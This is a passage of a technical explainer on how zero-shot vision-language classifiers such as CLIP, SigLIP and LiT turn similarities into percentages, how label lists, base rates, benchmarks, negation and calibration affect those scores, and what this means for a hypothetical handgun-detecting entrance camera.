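The odds between any two labels are $e^{s\,d}$, where $s$ is the logit scale and $d$ is the difference between their similarities. At a scale of 100, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 2.7. If a new template raised the similarity to "power drill" from 0.25 to 0.26 and left the other similarities unchanged, the probability of "handgun" would fall from 95.0% to 87.9%. Small changes in wording can therefore move a picture's score across an alarm threshold even when the top label stays the same.

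### Changing the list without changing the picture

The same picture gives very different percentages with other lists. In this table, the logit scale is 100 and the picture keeps its similarities to "handgun", "power drill" and "hair dryer":

| Label list | Result |
|---|---|
| The three labels above | handgun 95.0%, power drill 4.7%, hair dryer 0.2% |
| "Handgun" deleted | power drill 95.3%, hair dryer 4.7% |
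| "Pistol" added, also with 0.28 | handgun 48.7%, pistol 48.7%, power drill 2.4%, hair dryer 0.1% |
| Ten names for the drill in place of one, each with 0.25 | handgun 66.7%, each drill name 3.3%, hair dryer 0.2% |
| 1,000 unrelated labels added, each with 0.20 | handgun 72.1%, power drill 3.6%, hair dryer 0.2%, each unrelated label 0.02% |

Deleting "handgun" from the label list makes the system label a picture of a handgun as a power drill, with slightly more confidence than it had in the right answer. Adding "pistol" instead splits the probability between two correct labels. Neither reaches 50%, so an alarm set to go off at 90% for "handgun" does not go off.

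Only the odds between two given labels stay the same after these changes. "Handgun" is 20 times as probable as "power drill" on every list that contains both, as long as neither label is reworded.

Synonyms are easy to handle once the operator knows about them. The program can add up the percentages for "handgun" and "pistol", which gives 97.5%, or average their text embeddings into one label. The sum is higher than the original 95.0% because handguns now take up two of the four places on the list. Ten synonyms equally similar to the image would bring the sum to 99.5%. Each extra entry for a class raises its total, so a list assembled from a product catalogue, with forty kinds of drill and one "handgun", is biased against the handgun.

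The right threshold also depends on the length of the list. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs of members of Congress with a list of 300 occupations, and compared thresholds of 4% and 0.5%. At 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split among 300 labels gives each one 0.33%, so the lower threshold admitted labels barely more probable than an even split. On a list of three labels, the even split is 33% and a threshold of 4% would admit almost any label, so an operator who changes the list has to set the thresholds again.

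### Two tests with real pictures

In one of the failures shown in the LiT paper, the model was given a picture of a yawning face and ranked a text about a grinning face above the correct one. When Zhai and colleagues replaced the grinning-face text with one that described the yawning face as an emoji, the model ranked the new text first. They comment that one can easily force a desired answer by changing the other candidates. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens with ordinary lists. But they do show how easily a supplier could produce a convincing demonstration by choosing the candidates after seeing the picture.

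Radford and colleagues ran a larger test on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by age, gender and race. Their list had 21 labels. Fourteen combined the dataset's seven race categories with "man" or "woman". The other seven were "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". Nobody can tell from a face that a person is a criminal, and none of the pictures showed an animal, so assigning any of these seven labels was an error.

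CLIP assigned one of the animal labels to 4.9% of the pictures. The rate was about 14% for pictures of Black people and under 8% for every other group. CLIP assigned one of the crime labels to 16.5% of pictures of men and 9.8% of pictures of women. People under 20 were the most likely to receive either kind of label.

The researchers then added one more label, "child", and ran the same pictures again. The share with a crime or animal label changed as follows:

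| Age of the person | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The original list had no good label for a picture of a small child, since its labels described adults, criminals or animals. Adding a label for children removed most of the errors for young children and about half of those for teenagers. It did very little for adults, because the list already had labels for them. Completing a list can therefore fix errors caused by a missing label, but 15% of people in their twenties still received a crime or animal label.

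This test counted top labels, so adjusting the logit scale would not have changed its results. The softmax that produces the percentages still helps explain those results, because it gives every label equal weight before accounting for the picture. Seven of the 21 labels were harmful and could never be right, so a third of that weight went to them.

### What the percentage estimates

To see why every label gets the same weight, it helps to look at what training rewards. Radford and colleagues describe each training step as a made-up classification dataset with 32,768 classes and one example of each. For a picture $x$, one caption in the batch came with it, and the rest came with other pictures. Let $p(t)$ be the rate at which caption $t$ occurs over all the web pictures, and $p(t\mid x)$ the rate at which it occurs with pictures like $x$. If caption $j$ is the true one, the probability of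 seeing exactly these captions is

$$p(t_j\mid x)\prod_{k\neq j}p(t_k)$$

Before anyone looks at the captions, each is equally likely to be the true one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that caption $j$ belongs to the picture:

$$P(j)=\frac{r_j}{\sum_k r_k},\qquad r_j=\frac{p(t_j\mid x)}{p(t_j)}$$

The training loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal these. Since the model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{s\cos(x,t)}$, at that optimum

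$$s\cos(x,t)=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ may depend on the picture but not on the caption. The ratio is how many times more often the picture and the caption occur together than they would by chance. If one web picture in 10,000 has a given caption, but one in 50 pictures like this one does, the ratio is 200 and its logarithm is 5.3. If the picture doesn't change how likely the caption is, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

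*CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) gives this relation for both CLIP and SigLIP. It also shows how to convert the ratio back to a probability by multiplying it by $p(t)$, the caption's overall frequency. A zero-shot classifier skips this multiplication and applies the softmax to the ratios alone, which is correct only if all labels are equally common.

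The same ratio equals $p(x\mid t)/p(x)$, so it also measures how much more likely the picture is among pictures with that caption than among web pictures in general. The softmax over $K$ labels then gives the probability of each class, assuming that all $K$ were equally common beforehand and that exactly one is true. The formula has no term for how common each class is. An ordinary classifier usually adds a learned number, called a bias, to each class's logit, and this bias can reflect the class frequencies in its training data. Radford and colleagues note that CLIP's zero-shot classifier has no such bias.

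### Putting the real frequency back

An operator who knows how common the classes are can correct for this. Let $p_k$ be the softmax probability of label $k$, and $\pi_k$ the share of pictures at the entrance that show class $k$:

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k\,p_k}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p_j}$$

Adding $\log \pi_k$ to each logit before the softmax has the same effect.

Take a list of two labels, "handgun" and "harmless object", and an entrance where one picture in 1,000 shows a handgun. The system gives a picture 95% for "handgun". With equal weights this means that the picture is 19 times as typical of handguns as of harmless objects. But harmless objects are 999 times as common, so the odds are 19 to 999:

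$$\frac{0.95\times 0.001}{0.95\times 0.001+0.05\times 0.999}=1.9\%$$

The picture raises the probability from 0.1% to 1.9%, which is still far from 95% and below the 5% alarm threshold worked out earlier for this entrance. For the corrected probability to reach 5%, the uncorrected figure would have to be 98.1%, and for it to reach 50%, the uncorrected figure would have to be 99.9%. At a logit scale of 100, these uncorrected figures require gaps of 0.040 and 0.069 between the two similarities, compared with 0.029 for the displayed 95%.

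The result depends heavily on the assumed frequency. If one picture in 100 showed a handgun, the same 95% score would mean a 16% chance that the picture shows one, and if one in 10,000 did, it would mean a 0.2% chance. Operators rarely know these rates well, and someone who tests the system with replica pistols will show it handguns hundreds of times more often than they appear in real use.

The correction can also change which label is most probable. The earlier picture got 95.0% for "handgun", 4.7% for "power drill" and 0.2% for "hair dryer". If 50 drills and 10 hair dryers pass the camera for every handgun, the corrected figures are 28% for "handgun", 71% for "power drill" and 1% for "hair dryer". An operator who wants the most probable label would now choose "power drill", but if the aim is to avoid missing handguns, 28% is still more than enough to send the picture to a human.

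### Where the derivation breaks down

All of this would hold exactly for a perfectly trained model whose captions were class labels. Real models meet neither condition, and the captions are probably the bigger problem.

Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2024), in *CLIPCleaner*, spell out what it takes to get from a caption to a class. They use CLIP to find wrongly labelled pictures in training data, so they need the probability of a class $y$ given a picture $x$. They get there by way of the possible captions $z$:

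$$P(y\mid x)=\int Q(y\mid z)\,Q(z\mid x)\,dz$$

One assumption is that a decent caption contains everything in the picture that bears on the class. Feng and colleagues find another implicit in CLIP's original design, that the sentence "A photo of a {label}." implies its class with a probability of nearly 1. The integral runs over every caption the picture might have, but a classifier with one template samples only one caption per class. Feng and colleagues therefore have a language model write several sentences for each class that mention its typical features, such as an animal's colour or habitat.

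(Their formula for the last step differs from the one above. They take $e^{s\cos(x,t)}$ as proportional to the probability of the picture and caption occurring together, not to the ratio of that probability to chance. With wrong captions taken from other pictures in the batch, as in CLIP's training, the optimum is the ratio, so the frequency correction is still needed.)

Web captions don't fully meet these assumptions. People who photograph a pistol may write "my new Glock at the range" or the name of a film, but hardly anyone writes "A photo of a handgun," so the model has to extrapolate its similarity for that sentence from other sentences. Pictures with the word "handgun" in the caption also tend to show the handgun clearly, because it is the reason for the caption. The ratio therefore compares a picture with clear views of handguns, but the operator wants to know about pistols half hidden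 under a coat. Captions leave out things that are in the picture, too. A photo of a man with a drill on his belt may well have only his name as its caption.

A list of labels can also break the rule that exactly one is true. In one of the LiT paper's demonstrations, "Young woman with headache" gets 94.8% and "Sad woman" gets 4.0%. A woman with a headache may well be sad too, and the low figure doesn't mean that the image contains evidence against sadness. At the entrance, a visitor might carry both a drill and a handgun. The two labels then share the same 100%, so a clearly visible drill can lower the probability of "handgun" below the threshold. The case where no label is true needs separate methods.

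A trained model only approaches the optimum, and it has to express every ratio through two vectors of limited length and one shared logit scale. There is some evidence that the ratios are still informative. Uchiyama and colleagues used an existing CLIP model to weight the training pictures for a new one by their similarity to a single prompt, such as "A photo of pets". If the similarities express ratios, this weighting should make the training data resemble a collection of pet pictures. After four to six passes through the data, the new model was 2 to 8 points more accurate on a test of pet breeds than one trained without weights.

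That supports the direction of the ratios more than their size, because the method worked with ratios far from the theoretical ones. To avoid numerical overflow, Uchiyama and colleagues lowered the logit scale from almost 100 to 10 when they computed the weights. This roughly amounts to taking the tenth root of every ratio, so a picture 20 times as typical of pets as another got only 1.35 times its weight.

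The frequency correction, however, depends on the logit scale. If the scale is twice as large as it should be for the entrance, the true ratio behind the displayed 95% is 4.4, the square root of 19, and the corrected probability is 0.4% instead of 1.9%. If the scale is half as large as it should be, the true ratio is 361, or 19 squared, and the corrected probability is 27%. The operator would need to check the scale against labelled pictures from the entrance before applying the correction. Otherwise, the corrected figure may be wrong by a factor of ten, even though it looks more reliable than the original.

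### Sigmoid scores

SigLIP's sigmoid computes each label's percentage separately, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100. With the invented scale of 100 and bias of −27 from earlier, the picture with similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 gets 73% for "handgun", 12% for "power drill" and 0.7% for "hair dryer".

Deleting "handgun" from the list leaves "power drill" at 12%, whereas the softmax raised it to 95.3%. Adding "pistol" leaves "handgun" at 73%. Two labels can both score high if a visitor carries both objects. This form of answer is much better for a yes-or-no question such as whether the picture contains a handgun.

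The number itself is harder to interpret. In a batch of $N$ pictures and $N$ captions, each picture has one true caption and $N-1$ wrong ones. The same reasoning as for the softmax gives the optimum of the sigmoid loss:

$$s\cos(x,t)+b=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}-\log(N-1)$$

Because the bias fixes the overall level, the logarithm of the number of wrong captions per picture replaces the unknown term $c(x)$. The sigmoid score therefore estimates the probability that a picture and a text belong together when only one pair in $N$ does. Doubling the batch size would roughly halve the odds for every label, even with the same pictures and labels.

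This has an odd consequence for common objects. Suppose a class makes up a share $q$ of all web pictures, and captions with its label are spread evenly over its pictures. For a picture of that class the ratio is $1/q$, and the ideal sigmoid score is

$$\frac{1}{1+q\,(N-1)}$$

With a batch of 32,768, a class that makes up one picture in 100,000 gets a score of 75% when it is present, while a class that makes up one picture in 100 gets only 0.3%, even though the label is just as correct. Real models don't follow this formula exactly, since no label is spread evenly and training stops short of the optimum. But the formula shows why a correct label can have a low sigmoid score, and why using one threshold for all labels is a bad idea.

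Users often apply a softmax to SigLIP's scores anyway. Mantini and Shah (2026), in *BiCLIP*, call this the typical way to get class probabilities from SigLIP, despite its sigmoid-based training, and justify it as consistent with the classification task. A classification test has exactly one right answer per picture, so percentages that add up to 100 suit it. The softmax also lets people run SigLIP with software written for CLIP and compare the two. Because the bias is the same for every label, the softmax cancels it, and its dependence on batch size goes with it. The low scores for common objects disappear too, because the labels are now measured against each other.

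The softmax has another advantage at the entrance. A sigmoid score compares the picture with web pictures in general. Every picture from the camera shows a doorway from above in poor light, which could raise or lower its similarity to "handgun" whatever the visitor is carrying. If these conditions shift all the similarities by the same amount, the softmax removes the shift, but the sigmoid doesn't. A badly lit handgun can then keep its 95% under the softmax, for the same reason that the unlisted hair dryer got 95% earlier.

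Mantini and Shah offer some evidence on how well a fixed similarity level could separate right labels from wrong ones. On a collection of texture photographs, they measured the angles between CLIP's picture and text embeddings for matching and non-matching pairs. The two distributions overlapped with an area of 0.539, where 0 means complete separation and 1 means none. They conclude that a simple dot product isn't adequate for reliable classification. That seems too strong for the softmax, which only compares labels for the same picture and can succeed even if the similarity level varies from picture to picture. The overlap is a fair reason for caution about a sigmoid score with a fixed cutoff, which amounts to a single threshold on the similarity. However, textures are an especially difficult case, and CLIP wasn't trained to keep similarities at a common level.

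Softmax and sigmoid both rank the labels by similarity, so the choice between them doesn't affect which label comes first. A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore the same either way, and a buyer can't tell from it whether "95%" on the screen is a softmax or a sigmoid score. The buyer has to ask, and should also ask for the label list, the templates and the logit scale, since the percentage can't be reproduced without them. With a sigmoid score, the operator needs a separate threshold for each label, set on pictures from the entrance with and without the object. Softmax thresholds hold only for that label list, so adding "pistol" later means setting them again.

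## What accuracy benchmarks show and leave out

Accuracy depends only on which label the model scores highest, so researchers can measure it without deciding what the model's percentages mean. LiT's 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet is good evidence that such a model can distinguish a thousand kinds of common things in ordinary photographs. It is weak evidence that the model can recognize a pistol half hidden under a coat, and almost no evidence that it can correctly apply a label such as "person without a weapon".

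### LiT's scores and the tests behind them

In the LiT paper, Zhai and colleagues report results on ImageNet and on several harder relatives of it. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the top label was right:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 77.2 | 72.3 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 70.1 | 92.2 | 75.8 | not given |
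| LiT, private data | 85.2 | 79.8 | 94.9 | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| LiT, public data | 75.7 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 37.8 | 54.5 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 75.8 | 63.8 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 26.5 |

ImageNet's test set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. ImageNet-v2 contains new pictures collected in much the same way. ImageNet-R has drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which explains ResNet-50's 0.5% accuracy on it. ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles and in odd places.

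CLIP, the public LiT model and the ResNet-50 score within half a point of each other on ImageNet, but 72.3%, 54.5% and 26.5% on ObjectNet. A buyer who knows only the ImageNet figure can't tell which of them would perform well in an unfamiliar setting.

Later models have improved mostly on the harder test sets. SigLIP 2 matches LiT on ImageNet but is more than five points ahead on ObjectNet.

ImageNet has classes for some objects the entrance camera may see, including revolvers, power drills, umbrellas and hair dryers. Only 50 of its 50,000 pictures belong to the revolver class, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose at most 0.1 points and could still score 85%. ImageNet accuracy also treats a revolver labelled as a rifle the same as one labelled as a hair dryer. An operator should therefore ask for the accuracy on each class and which other classes the model confuses it with.

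### Counting, distance and angle

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) is broader, with 19 tasks in three groups. The natural tasks use ordinary photographs of things like pets and flowers. The specialised tasks use satellite and medical images. The structured tasks mostly use computer-generated scenes, and the model has to count the objects, judge how far away the nearest one is, or work out the angle at which an object is turned.

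The main results of the LiT paper include only the average for the seven natural tasks. LiT scored 74.7% without labelled examples of each task, compared with 72.6% for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on such examples. In the appendix, Zhai and colleagues plotted the structured-task scores of many zero-shot models that they had built for the paper, and none did significantly better than random guessing. Trying different wordings barely helped with counting or angles, but labels running from "very nearby" to "very distant" raised scores on distance by up to 3.9 points.

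That search used 800 labelled pictures per task, so the scores on the natural tasks are somewhat higher than an operator without labelled pictures should expect. The models stayed near chance on the structured tasks even with this help, which makes their failure there more convincing.

CLIP's results call for similar caution because its developers repeatedly checked validation sets while building it. They also describe their main collection of 27 test datasets as somewhat haphazard and "undeniably co-adapted with the development and capabilities of CLIP". CLIP's average score on these datasets probably overstates how well it would do on a task its developers didn't have in mind.

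CLIP is also poor at counting, and its developers found that it can be near chance at judging the distance to the nearest car. LiT's image tower was trained beforehand and kept frozen, but CLIP's learned from captions, so freezing can't be the whole explanation. If the operator of the entrance camera adds the labels "one person" and "two people" to also catch people who slip in behind someone else, these results give no reason to trust the answer. An object detector is a better tool for this because it marks each person separately, so a program can count them.

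### Test pictures the model may have seen

A model trained on billions of web pictures may have seen some of the test pictures before. To find out how much this matters, Zhai and colleagues searched their 4 billion training pairs for near-duplicates of pictures from the benchmarks, and trained LiT with three versions of the data:

| Removed from the training pairs | Number removed | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet accuracy, larger model |
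|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70.2% | 80.2% |
| Near-duplicates of test pictures | 2.6 million | 70.2% | 80.2% |
| Near-duplicates of the benchmarks' test and training pictures | 3.6 million | 69.9% | 80.0% |

The differences are tiny, and the headline results use the strictest version. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a model trained on so much data may not memorise the duplicates.

A simpler explanation is that the image tower was frozen in all three versions, and its earlier training data had already gone through the strictest form of duplicate removal. Only the text tower could learn from the duplicates, so the experiment is weak evidence about models whose image tower also learns from web pictures.

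CLIP's developers measured the overlap between that contrastive model's training data and the test sets, but didn't remove it. The median overlap across 35 datasets was 2.2%, and overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain they found was 0.6 points, on a set of bird species with 12.1% overlap. They couldn't check how many duplicates their detector had missed among the 400 million training pictures. Still, both papers suggest that copied test pictures add little to the scores.

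However, removing copies of test pictures from the training data leaves other pictures of the same subjects. If a test picture shows a revolver, the training data will still have thousands of pictures of other revolvers with the word "revolver" in the caption.

### How common the class is on the web

CLIP can do poorly on images unlike those it was trained on. It classified only 88% of handwritten test digits correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels. When CLIP's developers searched its training data, they found almost no pictures that looked like the test digits.

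Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* by counting how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names and nouns from captions, occur in five training collections. They counted a training pair only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program detected it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

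For the CLIP models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training pairs that show the concept, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Every tenfold increase in $f$ adds $b$ points. If $b$ were 10, going from 1,000 to 10,000 pairs would add ten points, and the next ten points would take another 90,000 pairs.

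Udandarao and colleagues tested whether the trend came from training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, since common concepts have more of those. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy changed drastically but still followed the concept counts. This control is much stricter than removing near-duplicates.

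They also found that most concepts are rare, and that the same ones tend to be rare in every collection. Even models trained on OpenAI's and Google's private data did much worse on a new test of rare concepts. Switching suppliers is therefore unlikely to help an operator who needs to recognise a rare class. The web has many photographs of factory-made handguns, for example, but probably far fewer of home-made ones.

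In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found a milder effect of class frequency. CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet class correlated less with the class's frequency than ordinary classifiers' accuracy did, and the correlation weakened further as the training data grew. The researchers attribute part of this weaker correlation to the way CLIP trains on batches. In one of their setups, a batch of 1,024 captions contained only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a rare class often didn't have to compete with many of the common ones. When they gave an ordinary classifier a random selection of classes at each training step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a comparable CLIP model.

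The two findings are compatible. Udandarao and colleagues averaged over groups of concepts with similar counts, which hides the differences within each group, while Wen and colleagues compared single classes. Accuracy can be lower on average for rare concepts even if the count is a poor predictor for any one of them. An operator with a rare class should test it more because it is rare, but the model may still classify it well.

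### Familiar objects in new combinations

A camera also records combinations of objects that are rare on the web, such as a handgun next to a pushchair. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on captioned photographs whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. They checked whether the right picture was among the first ten results for its caption. The models did about as well on these photographs as on familiar combinations.

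The models' performance depended on the geometric mean of the two objects' counts in the training data. If one object occurs in 10,000 training pairs and the other in a million, the mean is 100,000. Making either object ten times rarer divides the mean by about 3.2, so an object's rarity still matters when the other object is common.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on generated images that each combine an ImageNet class with another object. CLIP's accuracy had a 0.99 correlation with how much more often the two concepts occur together in the training data than they would by chance. The accuracy gap was 18%, and larger models helped only a little.

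The difference may come from the tests. Finding a caption's picture among the first ten results is easier than putting the right class first, and real photographs contain more plausible combinations than generated ones. The entrance camera has to put the right class first, so the less favourable result is probably the better guide. Many pictures of handguns on the web show them at shooting ranges, in shops or on film posters, so a test at the entrance should include handguns next to handbags, umbrellas and pushchairs.

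### Does robustness come from the data or the method?

CLIP lost far less accuracy on harder variants of ImageNet than earlier models with similar ImageNet scores, shrinking the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the variants by up to 75%. Its developers listed several possible reasons: its training data was large and varied, it used language, and it was not trained on ImageNet.

They tested the last of these by fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings with ImageNet's labels. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven harder sets fell slightly, with a loss of 3.8 points on ObjectNet. In a similar comparison in the LiT paper, the image model scored 70.5% on ObjectNet after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and 82.5% when Zhai and colleagues froze it and trained a text tower instead. Adapting a model closely to one collection of pictures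 seems to make it less robust on others. An operator who fine-tunes a model on pictures from one entrance should therefore test it again before using it at another.

The training data matters too. According to Wen and colleagues' survey of earlier work, several studies trace CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its data. Another study removed pictures like those in the harder tests from the data and found that CLIP remained robust, which suggests that its robustness doesn't come simply from training on similar pictures. The two LiT models in the first table also suggest that data matters, since they share a method but score 82.5% and 54.5% on ObjectNet. However, the model trained on private data is also larger, so size may explain part of the gap.

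Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, show that robustness also depends on what changes in the picture. They compared 84 CLIP models with 127 models trained without captions, using ImageNet pictures annotated for ten visual factors. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the others on six factors, including unusual colour and texture, but worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects.

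The source of the training data also mattered. CLIP models trained on LAION, a public web collection, handled unusual shapes better, while those trained on OpenAI's data handled unusual backgrounds and poses better. The pattern was the same for models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs.

A pistol partly hidden under a coat and seen from above combines an unusual pose with a partial view. CLIP's reputation for robustness is therefore least reliable for images like this, which matter most at the entrance.

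### Why "person without a weapon" is a bad label

An operator who wants a label for the harmless case might choose "person without a weapon". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tests negated phrases like this with NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples based on photographs, videos and medical images.

In one benchmark task, the model must choose the true sentence about a picture from four options. A sentence may affirm an object, deny one, or do both, as in "This image includes A but not B." Guessing would give 25%. Most CLIP models scored at or just above that, and the best result was 39%, by OpenAI's CLIP on pictures from COCO. On another set of photographs, CLIP got 82% of the questions right when the true sentence affirmed an object, but 3% when it denied one.

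A score of 3% is far below chance, so the errors must be systematic. Suppose a picture shows a dog, and the true option is "This image does not include a cat." If "not" has little effect on the text tower's output, that sentence will match the picture poorly, because there is no cat in it, and the false sentence "This image does not include a dog" will match well. The models often chose false sentences of this kind.

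Alhamoud and colleagues also tested searches that include negation, such as "a beach with no people". When they added negation to COCO captions, the share of searches that returned the right picture in the first five results fell by about 7 percentage points. They then generated 10,000 pairs of pictures in which only one picture in each pair contains a given object. On these pairs, the share fell by 18 points even for ConCLIP, which was trained specifically to handle negation.

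Across models from 86 million to 632 million parameters, larger ones did no better on the multiple-choice questions. SigLIP and a recent image model with a text tower trained by LiT did no better either. Two medical models had to decide whether a chest X-ray "shows" or "does not show" lung opacity. Their accuracy was 15.8 and 33.2 points lower than when they chose between two named conditions.

Training does little to teach a model the word "no". *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a count that found negation in at most 0.7% of training captions, or about 230 in a CLIP batch of 32,768. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that many of these captions don't match their pictures. Two captions in the same batch also hardly ever differ only in a "no", so the model can almost always find the right caption while ignoring the word. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) likewise argues that the problem lies partly in how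 training compares images with texts, and not only in a shortage of data.

Suppose a picture of an armed visitor at an entrance has a similarity of 0.270 to "person with a weapon" and 0.265 to "person without a weapon". With a logit scale of 100, the softmax gives 62% and 38%. A picture of an unarmed visitor might have similarities of 0.220 and 0.215, which give the same percentages. If the text tower gives the two labels nearly the same embedding, the percentages mostly reflect the labels' wording and hardly depend on the picture.

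### Attempts to teach negation

Alhamoud and colleagues had a language model write tens of millions of captions that mention objects absent from the image and fine-tuned CLIP on them. CLIP's multiple-choice score on COCO rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, and to 54.4% when they also trained it on multiple-choice questions. The same language model wrote the training and test sentences through a similar procedure, so the gain might be smaller for labels that an operator writes.

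For searches with a negation, the share that returned the right picture in the top five rose from 48.0% to 57.8%. But fine-tuning on the same pictures with their original captions raised it to 54.5%, so about two thirds of the gain didn't come from training on negation. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, argue more generally that search scores can't reliably show whether a model understands negation. They use a multimodal language model as a judge instead. They also found a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation, and used it to make CLIP respond better to negated texts without fine-tuning. *Not Just What's There* also leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds separate components for negation, because fine-tuning the text tower can damage what it has already learned.

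A supplier who claims to have solved the negation problem should say which kind of negation the tests covered. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) distinguishes denying an object that is in the picture from denying one that is absent. For the entrance camera, the dangerous error is a high score for "person without a weapon" when a weapon is visible, which testing only unarmed visitors would not reveal.

This would not be a good label even if the model handled negation perfectly, because a photograph can show only that no weapon is visible, not that the person doesn't have one. The operator can instead score the label "handgun", set a threshold using pictures with and without handguns, and describe images that score below it as "no handgun detected".

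### Who is holding what

Labels without a negation can fail in a similar way. Alhamoud and colleagues suspect that CLIP's text tower takes a "bag-of-words" shortcut, in which the embedding depends on which words occur but hardly on how they fit together. Consider these two labels:

- "a guard with a handgun and a visitor with a drill"
- "a guard with a drill and a visitor with a handgun"

Two labels can contain the same words even though only one describes a picture that should set off an alarm. If the embedding ignored word order, both labels would have the same similarity to every picture, and a softmax over the two would always give each 50%. Similarly, a model that can't connect each colour with its object will confuse "a black pistol and an orange drill" with "an orange pistol and a black drill". The difference matters because an orange pistol is more likely to be a toy.

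Wiedemer and colleagues point out that a simple search engine could find pictures with two objects by searching for one and then filtering for the other, without considering how they interact. Good results on new combinations of objects therefore don't show whether a model captures those interactions. They expect their method to work less well for matching attributes to several objects. A proper test has to give the model a true caption and a false one with the same words in a different order.

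One remedy is to include such false captions in training. NegCLIP learned from captions with shuffled words but scored 28.6% on the COCO negation questions, compared with 39.2% for ordinary CLIP. A model trained to handle word order may therefore still fail on negation. Training for composition can also make a model worse at ordinary classification. To avoid this, *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) trains on individual concepts instead of altered captions. Its model did better than other composition-aware models on 11 standard classification tests, most clearly on types of car and aircraft. A buyer should ask for both ordinary classification accuracy and composition results for the same version of a model.

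### Checking a label before testing it

Before collecting any test pictures, an operator can ask whether each class is common on the web, visible as a single object, and free of negation and counting. Some labels for the entrance camera would come out like this:

| Label | Problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "umbrella" | None expected | Test it as it is |
| "handgun" | Common on the web, but usually in plain view | Test it with half-covered handguns seen from above |
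| "home-made pistol" | Probably rare on the web | Use "handgun", and test home-made ones separately |
| "visitor holding a handgun" | Depends on who is holding the object | Detect people and handguns separately, then check who is holding what |
| "two people" | Counting | Count people with an object detector |
| "person without a weapon" | Negation, and absence isn't visible | Score "handgun" and set a threshold |

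The operator can check how common a class is by searching the captions of a public collection such as LAION-400M. This can help even if the supplier's training data is secret, because Udandarao and colleagues found that the same concepts tend to be common in very different collections. The number of matching captions is only a rough guide, because many captions mention things that their pictures don't show. Looking at a few dozen of the matching pictures can also show whether the object appears in them as it would at the entrance.

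## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

To test the entrance camera's percentages, the operator needs labelled pictures, as in an accuracy test, and the model's confidence in each answer. On public test sets, the confidence of OpenAI's CLIP models typically differs from their accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points on average. For some similar models, the gap is more than 10 points. LiT's gap stayed within 10 points in the main published measurement. These figures don't measure how often a handgun alarm would be right.

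### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the pictures into groups, called bins, by the model's confidence in its top label. For each bin, the tester works out the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of pictures in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

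Here $n$ is the number of test pictures, $M$ the number of bins, and $n_m$ the number of pictures in bin $m$. The accuracy in that bin is $\text{acc}_m$, and the average confidence is $\text{conf}_m$. An invented test with 100 pictures might look like this:

| Pictures | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

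The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05, which many papers write as 5%. The model is overconfident in the upper row and underconfident in the lower one, but both errors raise the ECE in the same way. At the entrance, overconfidence would cause false alarms and underconfidence would cause missed handguns. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence, so it also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in each bin.

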